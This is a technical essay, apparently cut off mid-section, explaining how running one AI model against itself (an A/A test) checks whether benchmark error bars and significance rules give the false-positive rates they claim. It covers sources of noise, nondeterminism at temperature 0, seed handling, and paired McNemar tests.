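# Testing the error bars of AI benchmarks by comparing a model with itself

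## What benchmark error bars promise and how a model compared with itself can test them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Scores depend partly on luck, so many benchmark reports include error bars and describe a gap between two models as "statistically significant" when it is large compared with the bars. A same-model comparison, or A/A test, checks such claims. The evaluator runs one model twice, labels the runs as if they came from two different models, and applies the report's own rule for declaring a difference. Any difference the evaluator finds this way is false, because both runs used the same model. If false differences occur much more or much less often than the rule's stated error rate, something is wrong with the error bars or with how people read them.

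### Scores, error bars and false positives

Consider a model that gets 350 of 500 questions right, a score of 70%. Readers rarely care about those 500 questions for their own sake. They want to know how the model does on questions of that kind, and a different 500 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that movement. For right-or-wrong marking it needs only the score $p$ and the number of questions $N$:

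$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

The standard error is 2.05 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives a range from about 66.0% to 74.0%. The 95% is a property of the procedure. If evaluators repeatedly drew 500 fresh questions and computed an interval from each set, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true average.

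Now suppose a second model scores 75% on another 500 questions. Its standard error is 1.94 points, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2.05^2 + 1.94^2} \approx 2.82$ points. By the usual rule, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 5.5 points here, so a lead of 5 points falls just short. Many reports express this comparison as a p-value, which Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define as the probability of an effect at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Here it is about 0.08, above the customary cut-off of 0.05.

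A false positive is a declared difference between two models that are in fact equal. With a cut-off of 0.05, the rule should make that mistake in 5% of comparisons between equal models. This intended rate is the nominal level. The rate at which the rule actually makes the mistake is its false positive rate, which can't be worked out from the formula alone because the formula relies on assumptions about where the luck comes from. The calculation above is an unpaired test, which assumes that the scores come from separate sets of questions, but on most benchmarks every model answers the same questions. The two scores are therefore linked, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares them to measurements on the same patients before and after a treatment. A paired test accounts for this link by comparing the models question by question.

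### Two kinds of luck

A language model can answer the same question differently on different tries, because it normally picks its words partly at random. This gives a score a source of variation that most school exams and medical trials have no means of measuring. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the luck of the questions with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Write $A$ for the mark on one question (1 or 0), $x$ for the question and $\epsilon$ for the randomness in answering it. Then

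$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right is question noise, the variation in the model's chance of success from question to question. It makes the score depend on which questions the benchmark contains. The second is answer noise, the variation between tries at the same question, averaged over the questions. (Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise.) Dividing either term by $N$ and taking the square root gives the corresponding standard error.

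Two hypothetical models that each score 70% on 500 questions show the difference between question noise and answer noise. A steady model always gets the same 350 questions right and the same 150 wrong, so its variance of 0.21 is all question noise. An erratic model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, so its variance, also 0.21, is all answer noise. The formula gives both models an error bar of 2.05 points. On a rerun of the same 500 questions, the steady model scores exactly 70% again, but the erratic model's score varies with a standard deviation of 2.05 points.

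Real models fall in between, and a model's score can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, an October 2026 paper, reports a retest of two models on items they had already seen. In one group of 18 flawed problems, which a model should reject, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

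Which kind of noise is larger depends on the comparison. When two models answer the same questions, question difficulty affects the gap between their scores only to the extent that it favours one model over the other, and the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in these comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. It was about a sixth as large as the standard error due to answers for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

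Question noise is sometimes larger than answer noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8, but question noise dominated at 0.2 (temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words). Question noise can also dominate when measuring the average score on a benchmark rather than the gap between two models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) traced about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, to the choice of questions.

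### What published bars cover

An error bar can cover answer noise, question noise or both, and published error bars differ in which they cover. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models used the simple formula above, by Wang's account. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, that formula gives roughly 7 points either side, so two models have to differ by about 10 points before an unpaired test separates them. Terminal-Bench, a 2026 benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, took its intervals from the spread between repeated runs, so they cover only answer noise. Wang considers this an error because readers want to know about command-line ability in general, and another set of tasks might have ranked the models differently. According to Messing, Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes between pairs of answers, and the automated benchmark AlpacaEval publish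 intervals for the sampling of items. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separates out the variance due to prompt wording or temperature.

Some recent papers are more explicit. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for spotting money laundering, reports the standard deviation between five runs and the sampling error of its test set separately, and neither is consistently larger. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, uses a bootstrap, which redraws the benchmark's entries at random 10,000 times and measures how much the results vary. For the one headline pair it tests, the interval for the difference runs from +0.001 to +0.035, which excludes zero, so the difference counts as significant. But *HALLMARK* also reports that this difference is smaller than the hosted models' drift between one collection of answers and the next. Such drift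 is a run-level disturbance, meaning anything that moves many answers of one run together, and redrawing entries from a single run can't detect it.

*Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) makes the strongest claim, with perhaps the least support. Seven models each wrote 94 software repositories once, and automated tests produced tens of thousands of pass-or-fail results per model. A paired test and a bootstrap gave p-values below 0.05 for the ranking of the top models, and the paper concludes that the differences reflect real ability "rather than sampling noise from the single generation runs". But hundreds of those results can depend on one generated program, and a single early mistake could make them all fail. If the analysis counted each result as separate evidence, its error bars are far too narrow. This can't be checked with one attempt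 per repository, but it could be if one of the seven models wrote all 94 repositories twice.

### Where the method comes from

Web companies have relied on this kind of check for years. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to two random groups of users; in an A/A test, both groups get the same page. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running A/A tests regularly, and expect about 5% of them to show a difference at the 95% confidence level. *The A/A Test*, a chapter in a 2020 textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, notes that the tests "fail many times in practice". One well-known cause closely resembles the problem with the software benchmark above. In *Online Experiments*, Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) warn against treating page views as independent, because views by the same user are correlated. Treating them as independent understates the standard deviation,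 so too many experiments look significant.

These checks take little effort for a web company, which can split its old logs into random halves as often as it likes. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes 200 such splits for a healthy metric, of which about 10 should have been significant by chance and 9 were. In a typical Microsoft product, however, 10–15% of metrics failed the check, which uses the whole range of p-values and not only the count below 0.05. Under a sound rule, p-values from A/A tests spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fifth fall below 0.2 and half below 0.5. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, applied the same idea to 50 types of user activity, with 5,000 resampled comparisons for each. Most passed, but several departed clearly from the even spread.

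Economists run a similar test with invented laws instead of identical web pages. A common way to estimate a law's effect is to compare the change over time in states that passed it with the change in states that didn't. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, took 21 years of data on women's wages, picked 25 of the 50 US states and a starting year at random, and estimated the "effect" of a law that never existed. They repeated this at least 200 times. The standard method should have found an effect in about 5% of trials, but it found one in 67.5% of the trials on individual records, and in up to 45% after they allowed for the similarity of wages within one state and year. The error rate stayed high because a state's wages this year resemble its wages last year, so 21 years of data hold much less independent evidence than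 the formula assumes. More recently, Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, tested 13 estimators in more than 134,000 placebo studies. Performance varied between states at least as much as between estimators, so the results of such a test may not hold in a new setting.

The best-known audit concerns brain scans. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson analysed scans of people at rest as if the volunteers had been doing a task, so any brain activity the software linked to the task was a false positive. In *Cluster failure* (2016) they reported 3 million such analyses at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The standard methods were too cautious for single points in the brain and invalid for clusters of neighbouring points. *Brain scans are prone to false positives, study says* (Miller, 2016) gave the worst rate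 as 70% under certain common settings. Critics asked whether resting scans contain no effect, since every volunteer had the same pretend schedule. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols randomized the schedules and got no lower rates, but traced some of the false positives in one data set to physiological artifacts. They also acknowledged that the first paper had implied that its findings applied more widely than they did, and estimated that at least 10% of some 23,000 published studies had used the most problematic setting.

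### The audit, applied to a benchmark

For a benchmark report the procedure has four steps:

1. Take the report's decision rule exactly as it stands, including the formula, the cut-off, the number of runs per model and the treatment of missing answers. Small conventions matter here. *HALLMARK*, for instance, leaves a language model's "uncertain" verdicts out of its rates, so two runs of one model may not even cover the same entries.
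2. Feed the rule two runs of one model with the same settings. Each run, or group of runs if the report averages several, is one arm of the comparison.
3. Repeat with new runs, and record each p-value as well as each verdict.
4. Divide the number of declared differences by the number of comparisons, and set the result against the nominal level.

A rate well above 5% means the bars are too narrow for the variation between runs. If the standard deviation of the gap between two runs is twice what the rule assumes, the rate rises from 5% to about 33%.

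A false-alarm rate near zero also shows that the error bars don't match the variation in the data. One faulty metric at Microsoft was significant in none of 200 A/A splits. A logging error had credited one user with over a million clicks, and whichever group that user landed in, the inflated variance pushed the p-value to about 0.32. The same error would have hidden real effects in every genuine experiment that week. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests whether an online provider is serving the model it advertises, raised one false alarm in 864 comparisons between two halves of a single model's output, or about 0.1% against a nominal 5%. Such a low rate may suit a test used to accuse companies of swapping models, but it is a drawback if the test also misses real swaps.

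A test can have a low false-positive rate simply because the two runs rarely disagree. The retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* included eight same-model comparisons of 18 to 20 items each, and all eight gave a p-value of 1. In seven of them, the two runs disagreed on at most three items. With so few disagreements, the exact paired test can't give a p-value below 0.25, so those seven comparisons could not have produced a false positive.

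Suppose the steady and erratic models, which have the same score and the same published error bar, each answer the same 500 questions twice. Under the unpaired rule, the erratic model's two runs differ significantly about 5% of the time, as intended, while the steady model's never do. The steady model's runs never differ because its bar allows for a change of questions, and the rerun used the same ones. An auditor who saw only the zero could easily conclude that the bar was too wide, when it may be about right for a claim about questions the model has never seen.

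## Deciding what stays the same and what is drawn again

A same-model comparison can test an error bar only against the sources of randomness that differ between its two arms, which is why the steady model never failed the audit. So the auditor has to decide before running anything what the arms will share and what each will draw again. "The same model" can mean at least four things, so the auditor has to specify which one applies.

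### Four meanings of "the same model"

| What the arms share | What each arm draws afresh | Published claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| One set of saved answers | The marks | The gap is larger than the grader's own inconsistency |
| Weights, prompts and settings | The answers, and the state of the server | Model A beat model B on these questions in this setup |
| Weights and questions | The answers, plus the wording or a seed in the test software | Model A is better at these questions, however the evaluator asks them |
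| A training method and its data | The weights and the answers | Method A produces better models than method B |

Regrading saved answers takes few resources. If a program checks them against an answer key, no grade should change, and any change means there is a bug. Regrading is more informative when a person or another AI model does the grading, but it can't show whether the model being tested would give the same answers if it were run again.

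Sampling again from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) is the natural default. It redraws answer noise, and it also redraws run-level disturbances if the two arms run at different times or on different machines. Almost any claim that model A beats model B needs to survive this test, because if two runs of A can differ by as much as A and B do, the gap is poor evidence that A is better.

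Rewording the prompt, or changing small details of the harness (the program that sends the questions and collects the answers), tests a broader claim. Someone who reports that one model is better at using tools rarely means that it is better only with one exact prompt and harness. But if a company wants to know how a model performs with the exact prompt in its product, changing the prompt changes the system being tested, and a difference between the arms may be real.

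Even when the claim is broad, this version can mislead if each arm's wording never changes. Suppose the model really scores 2 points higher with wording X than with wording Y. If one arm always gets X and the other always gets Y, a good rule will detect the difference every time, given enough questions. That difference would be real, but it would come from the wordings rather than the models. The auditor can avoid this by drawing each arm's wording at random from a list fixed in advance. The false positive rate then shows how often the choice of wording could be mistaken for a difference between models.

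Claims about a training method need new training runs, which produce different weights and cost far more than new answers.

The wider versions redraw everything the narrower ones do. A rerun marked by an AI grader, for instance, redraws both the answers and the marks, so a high false positive rate could come from either. Regrading the saved answers would help separate the two causes. None of the four versions redraws the questions, so none can show whether an error bar correctly accounts for question noise.

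### Why a fully pinned rerun tests nothing

A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Evaluators often pin their seeds so that other people can reproduce their results, which is good practice. But if both arms use the same seeds and nothing else varies, the second arm only copies the first. Every answer matches, the two scores are equal, and the usual test statistic is

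$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\mathrm{SE}} = \frac{0}{\mathrm{SE}} = 0$$

for any standard error above zero. Suppose a report made an arithmetic mistake and published a standard error of 0.2 points where the correct figure was 2. Its rule would declare far too many differences between real models, yet it would pass this audit. A thousand pinned comparisons would give a thousand zeros and a false positive rate of 0%, and they would do the same for correct error bars. A report that takes its standard error from the spread between repeated runs would have a standard error of zero as well, which leaves the statistic undefined.

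LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for serving language models, that repeats its output exactly. The mode works even above temperature 0, because the user can attach a seed to each request, and it slows the server by about 34% on average. If an auditor gives each arm its own list of seeds, the answers vary as they normally would, and anyone can still reproduce both arms. The mode also removes the effect of server load, which helps an auditor who wants to measure answer noise alone, but not one who is checking scores from an ordinary server.

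Partial pinning is harder to spot. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, separates two causes of changing output: the random choice of words, which a seed controls, and small numerical differences inside the server, which it doesn't. If both arms share their seeds on an ordinary server, most answers will probably repeat and a few will change. The false positive rate will be low, but not suspiciously so, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the error bars are cautious. A cache that returns stored answers can cause the same mistake.

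### Why temperature 0 is not fully deterministic

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds 100.4 back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

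A model performs a very large number of additions for every token. To save time, servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends partly on the batch's size and shape. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can give the same prompt slightly different token scores in a batch than alone. The difference is usually in the last digit, so it matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But each new token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

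Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, says that the same request can get different answers mainly because the server's load varies, which changes the batch size. A server can therefore be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give a user different answers, because the user doesn't control who else is sending requests. The paper argues that an older explanation, that the many processors inside a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The quoted passage adds that servers without graphics chips have the same problem.

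Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Gains*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model on a hosted service, the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 verdicts (8%) changed between the two runs. When they sent the requests one at a time, only 4 (2%) changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because three repeats of a two-run comparison on these problems gave rates between 4.5% and 8%, but its direction fits the explanation. The remaining 2% may come from other customers' requests, which the service can still batch with the evaluator's own, or from something lower in the system that users can't see.

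*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a medical agent. The researchers gave models invented patient cases, repeated each case five times at temperature 0, and recorded decisions such as whether to admit the patient. Three of four models running on the researchers' own laptop chip never changed a decision. The fourth model's decisions still differed in 2.7% of comparisons between repeats, down from 23.8% at its default settings, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining differences. For a model on a hosted service, decisions differed in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3%.

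A rerun at temperature 0 therefore usually shows some variation, though on a local machine with no other load it can show none. It is also the wrong test for scores obtained at a higher temperature, because it may leave out most of the answer noise in those scores. The arms should use the same temperature as the reported scores.

### How much a rerun changes

Two quantities describe rerun noise: the share of questions whose verdict changes, and the movement of the average score. A short calculation links them. If the model has probability $p$ of getting a question right, two independent runs disagree on it with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is also the variance of the difference between the two marks. Write $d$ for the average share of questions on which two runs disagree, and $N$ for the number of questions. If questions vary independently of one another, then

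$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{gap between two runs}) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

For Xu and colleagues' 200 problems, where 8% of verdicts change, this gives 2 percentage points. The average moves much less than 8 points because changes from wrong to right partly offset changes from right to wrong.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found very little rerun noise. Three hosted models each answered the same 150 questions ten times at temperature 0. The questions came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model must call the right software functions with the right arguments. Across the ten runs, the smaller of two Llama models changed its result on 1 question (0.7%), the larger on 3 (2.0%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 4 (2.7%). The standard deviation of a model's score from run to run was between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

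Coding agents vary much more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined each model with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

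With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run per agent.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread between runs. For Qwen3-32B on one scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at temperature 0. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this doesn't show that temperature 0 increases the spread. But the spread wasn't smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs of settings.

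The two studies differ more in how many verdicts changed between runs than in how much the scores varied. Chen and colleagues had only 150 questions, and with fewer questions the same rate of changed verdicts makes the average vary more. By the formula above, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that two runs disagree on about 22% of the tasks, compared with roughly 1% or less for the function calls. DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding models, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five tries but only 15.5% all five times, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some tries and failed them in others.

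The length of the work probably explains much of this. A function call is short, and a near-tie between two tokens often makes no difference to whether the call is correct. The coding agents made about 31 tool calls per attempt, and each result went back into the model's input. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example at temperature 0, two attempts by Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens. Then one began to search for a particular class, looked in a single file, and later put its new code in the wrong place. The other began to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory, and fixed the bug.

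Difficulty matters as well, because the verdict rarely changes on a question that the model almost always gets right. On 1,163 problems that Xu and colleagues had selected near the limit of Qwen3-8B's ability, 18.9% changed verdict at temperature 0. Length wasn't the only thing that varied between these studies, which also used different models and servers, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from length and how much from difficulty. Either way, an evaluator can't apply an estimate of rerun noise from one benchmark to another.

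### What changes when the wording changes

Chen and colleagues also made four small changes to their prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a sentence that asked for a function call. Average scores differed by only about 2 points at most between any two wordings. But for two of the three models, rewording changed noticeably more individual results than rerunning did.

The paper's claim that rewording has 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning is misleading, because it divides a spread between individual questions by a spread between whole-run averages. An average over 150 questions varies about 12 times less than a single question does ($\sqrt{150} \approx 12$). When both spreads are per question, the ratio is about 4 for the smaller Llama model, 1.7 for Gemini and 1 for the larger Llama. Two wordings gave different results on about 2.7% of questions for the smaller Llama, compared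 with 0.1% for two reruns. The figures were about 3.4% and 1.2% for Gemini, and both were about 1% for the larger Llama.

A rerun with a fixed prompt would miss this extra variation, so error bars that pass that test could still be too narrow for a report's claim about tool use in general.

Sometimes a setting that nobody chose matters. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, traced such a case in Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 test cases that each end in a yes-or-no verdict. The harness uses the programming language Python and stores the names of the agent's tools in a "set", a collection with no fixed order. The order in which Python lists the names depends on a number called the hash seed, and Python draws a new one each time the program starts unless the user fixes it, so two runs can show the model the same tools in a different order.

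Bounite and Iklassov tested seven models on a server they had made deterministic. For every model, repeating a run with the same hash seed gave identical verdicts on all 400 cases. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of a model's verdicts but moved its average by at most 5 points. For Gemma-3-27B, two seeds gave different verdicts on 7% of cases but exactly the same average.

The evidence that tool order was responsible is strong. The researchers made 20,770 comparisons of a single case under two seeds. The verdict changed in none of the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds gave the same order, and in 1,313 of the 15,331 where the order differed. On a second benchmark, whose harness lists its tools in a fixed order, a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

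Pinning the hash seed in this study would have produced perfect agreement and hidden the seed's influence. Repeating the runs inside one Python process would have done the same, since the process keeps its seed. Starting each arm with a fresh seed would have exposed the variation. One seed also reorders the tools in every case of a run, so it can shift the whole run's results together. The averages in this study did vary somewhat more than they would if cases changed independently.

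Random variation in hosted models can hide the effect of the hash seed. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs through commercial services, 13.8% of verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, so they couldn't separate the seed's influence from this variation.

### Checking that the arms really are identical

Once the auditor has decided what to redraw, everything else should match. These checks catch the most likely mistakes:

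1. Compare the full text of the requests that the harness actually sent, including any that it sent again after a failure. Matching templates aren't enough. If the audit varies the wording on purpose, check that nothing else differs.
2. Record which model version the server reports with each answer, and stop if it changes. Chen and colleagues did this automatically. They also logged a "fingerprint" of the server's configuration, which changed often for the two Llama models without explaining the noise, so a new fingerprint alone is no reason to discard a run.
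3. Use the same harness code, temperature, length limit and grader, and handle retries and missing answers in the same way. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, the local models got a second try at a lower temperature when their output had the wrong format, and the early runs kept no record of how often this happened. Two arms with different numbers of retries would have had different settings in practice.
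4. Match the way the report ran its models. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the arms together in random order, so that changes in the server affect both equally. That is sensible for a new study. But if the published scores came from different days or machines, the audit should use different days or machines too, or it will remove a disturbance that the published error bars needed to cover. The effect can be large: Bounite and Iklassov found two copies of a server, started with identical options, that disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts.
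5. Count the changed answers before calculating any p-value. If there are none, look for a shared seed or a cache.

Bellibatlu and colleagues learned from their pilot why the first check matters. They wanted to know whether an agent's decisions changed with a patient's race, sex, insurance or knowledge of English. As a control, they ran each of four cases twice with the same patient description and recorded six decisions per case. Five of the 24 decisions changed between runs, more than in four of the five comparisons where the description differed.

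But the two control runs weren't identical. The model had declined one of the original requests, at the step where the agent prescribes medicine, and the replacement request included extra text about the cases being invented. Only one arm received that text. It directly affected two of the six types of decision, so it can't explain every possible change in the control. The researchers didn't repeat the pilot with matching prompts. At the rates they measured later, ordinary rerun noise would have changed about two or three of the 24 outcomes. The five changes in the control therefore reflect both the accidental rewording and normal variation, in unknown proportions, and the researchers left that count out of their later calculations. Their harness now reuses the same instruction when it resends a request.

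## Running both arms on the same questions

The simplest audit reuses the benchmark exactly as published, and both arms answer the same questions separately. An unpaired error bar then looks too wide, as in the steady model example, because it includes variation from a change of questions. The excess width depends mainly on the correlation between the model's own runs.

### Why question noise cancels

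Suppose the model has probability $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right. Two independent runs share the same $p_i$, so the difficulty of the question drops out of the gap and only the answer noise of the two runs remains:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_i(1-p_i) + p_i(1-p_i)\big] = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula $\sqrt{d/N}$, squared and written out question by question.

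The unpaired test looks only at the average score $\bar p$, and takes the variance of the gap to be $2\bar p(1-\bar p)/N$. That figure is larger, because by the law of total variance

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i) + \operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

and the last term is question noise. Its share of the total is the between-run correlation, $\rho = \operatorname{Var}(p_i)/[\bar p(1-\bar p)]$. The true variance of the gap is therefore only $1-\rho$ times what the unpaired test assumes. A gap that exceeds 1.96 of the test's standard errors has to exceed $1.96/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ true ones, which gives

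$$\text{false positive rate} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The erratic model from the first section has $\rho = 0$ and a rate of 5%. The steady model has $\rho = 1$ and a rate of zero.

A more typical model might score 70% on 500 questions, with $\rho = 0.6$. The unpaired standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.21/500}$, or 2.90 points. The true standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4}$ times that, or 1.83 points. The two runs disagree on about $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.21 \times 500 = 84$ questions, and about 0.2% of comparisons show a significant difference under the unpaired test. An auditor can also calculate $\rho$ from the share $d$ of questions on which the runs disagree, using $\rho = 1 - d/[2\bar p(1-\bar p)]$.

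Measured values of $\rho$ vary widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) call $\rho$ the intraclass correlation. To estimate it, they ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of tasks that need web search and other tools, $\rho$ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On a large benchmark, the unpaired test would have a false positive rate of 1.9% at the lower value and less than 0.01% at the higher. For Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents, the averages and spreads imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.5 in the median setting, which would give a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

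### Four rules applied to the same two runs

Reports and their readers use several rules to decide whether two scores differ. The table shows four of them applied to the 500-question example. The last column is for the case where the second model really is 5 points better and its answers correlate with the first model's as closely as two runs of the first model correlate with each other.

| Rule for declaring a difference | Gap it needs | False positive rate | Chance of detecting a real 5-point lead |
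|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test, p below 0.05 | 3.6 points | 5% | 78% |
| Unpaired test, p below 0.05 | 5.7 points | 0.2% | 36% |
| The two 95% intervals don't overlap | 8.0 points | About 0.001% | 5% |
| The rival's score lies outside one's own 95% interval | 4.0 points | 2.8% | 70% |

The overlap rule is the strictest because it adds the two half-widths, 4.0 points each. Independent errors partly offset each other, so their combined standard error is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. Even with separate questions in each arm, where the unpaired test would be correct, the overlap rule has a false positive rate of only about 0.6%.

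People do read leaderboards this way. Snorkel AI lists the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench with their 95% intervals, notes that the intervals overlap heavily, and concludes that "the rank order is real, but the gaps are smaller than they look". The intervals don't show that the rank order is real. The top two agents scored 84.7% ± 2.1 and 84.5% ± 2.6, and a fresh set of runs could easily reverse them. Two scores can also differ significantly even though their intervals overlap. The eighth agent's interval, 79.9% ± 3.0, overlaps the leader's, but an ordinary unpaired test on the two gives a p-value of about 0.01.

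Checking whether a rival's score falls outside one's own interval ignores the noise in the rival's score. In a same-model comparison, this mistake partly offsets the unwanted question noise, so the false positive rate depends on $\rho$. It is 17% when $\rho = 0$, exactly 5% when $\rho = 0.5$, and 2.8% in the example. Finding a 5% rate on one benchmark is therefore little evidence that the rate will be 5% on another.

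A rule that almost never raises a false alarm is also worse at detecting real differences, as the last column shows. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this effect for 40 comparisons between open models on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to detect the observed gap with the usual 80% probability. The ratio was close to $1/(1-\rho)$ throughout, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two different models.

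### Why a paired test passes

Under the identical-model null, both arms have the same chance $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right. The chance that the first arm gets it right and the second gets it wrong is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So a disagreement is equally likely to favour either arm, however hard the question is.

The exact McNemar test, named after the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published the original version in 1947, uses only this symmetry:

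1. Count the questions that only the first arm got right, $b$, and those that only the second arm got right, $c$. Ignore the rest.
2. Add them to get the number of discordant questions, $m = b + c$. If $m$ is zero, declare no difference.
3. Treat each discordant question as a fair coin toss, and calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$p = \min\!\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m}\right)$$

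4. Declare a difference if $p$ is at most 0.05.

With 20 discordant questions, a split of 15 to 5 gives a p-value of 0.041, which counts as a difference at the 5% level, while a split of 14 to 6 gives 0.115, which doesn't. No split falls between these two, so the test's false positive rate is 4.1%, the closest it can get to 5% without going over.

| Discordant questions | Most even split that counts as a difference | False positive rate |
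|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4.1% |
| 84 | 52 to 32 | 3.8% |

The 5% in the previous table therefore comes from the usual approximation, which compares $b - c$ with $1.96\sqrt{m}$. Kotawala simulated five versions of the paired test on 500 questions, and all of them had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the nominal 5%. The exact version detected slightly fewer real differences, 76% in the median case against 79% for the approximation. The choice of version can still determine whether a borderline result is significant at the 5% level. Two open models were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with about 10,000 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact one gave 0.054.

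Because the symmetry holds for any model and any mix of questions, a correctly programmed McNemar test is almost guaranteed to pass the audit. If it fails, either the code has a bug or the discordant questions don't behave like independent coin tosses. When Bounite and Iklassov applied the exact test to 52 pairs of runs that differed only in their seeds, it rejected 3, in line with the two or three expected at a 5% rate.

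### Using the test to find small losses

Companies often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits, and want to know whether this made it worse. The compressed model usually agrees with the original on most questions, so a paired test suits the problem well. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a team at Amazon applied a one-sided McNemar test, which can detect only a drop in accuracy, to several compressed models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total.

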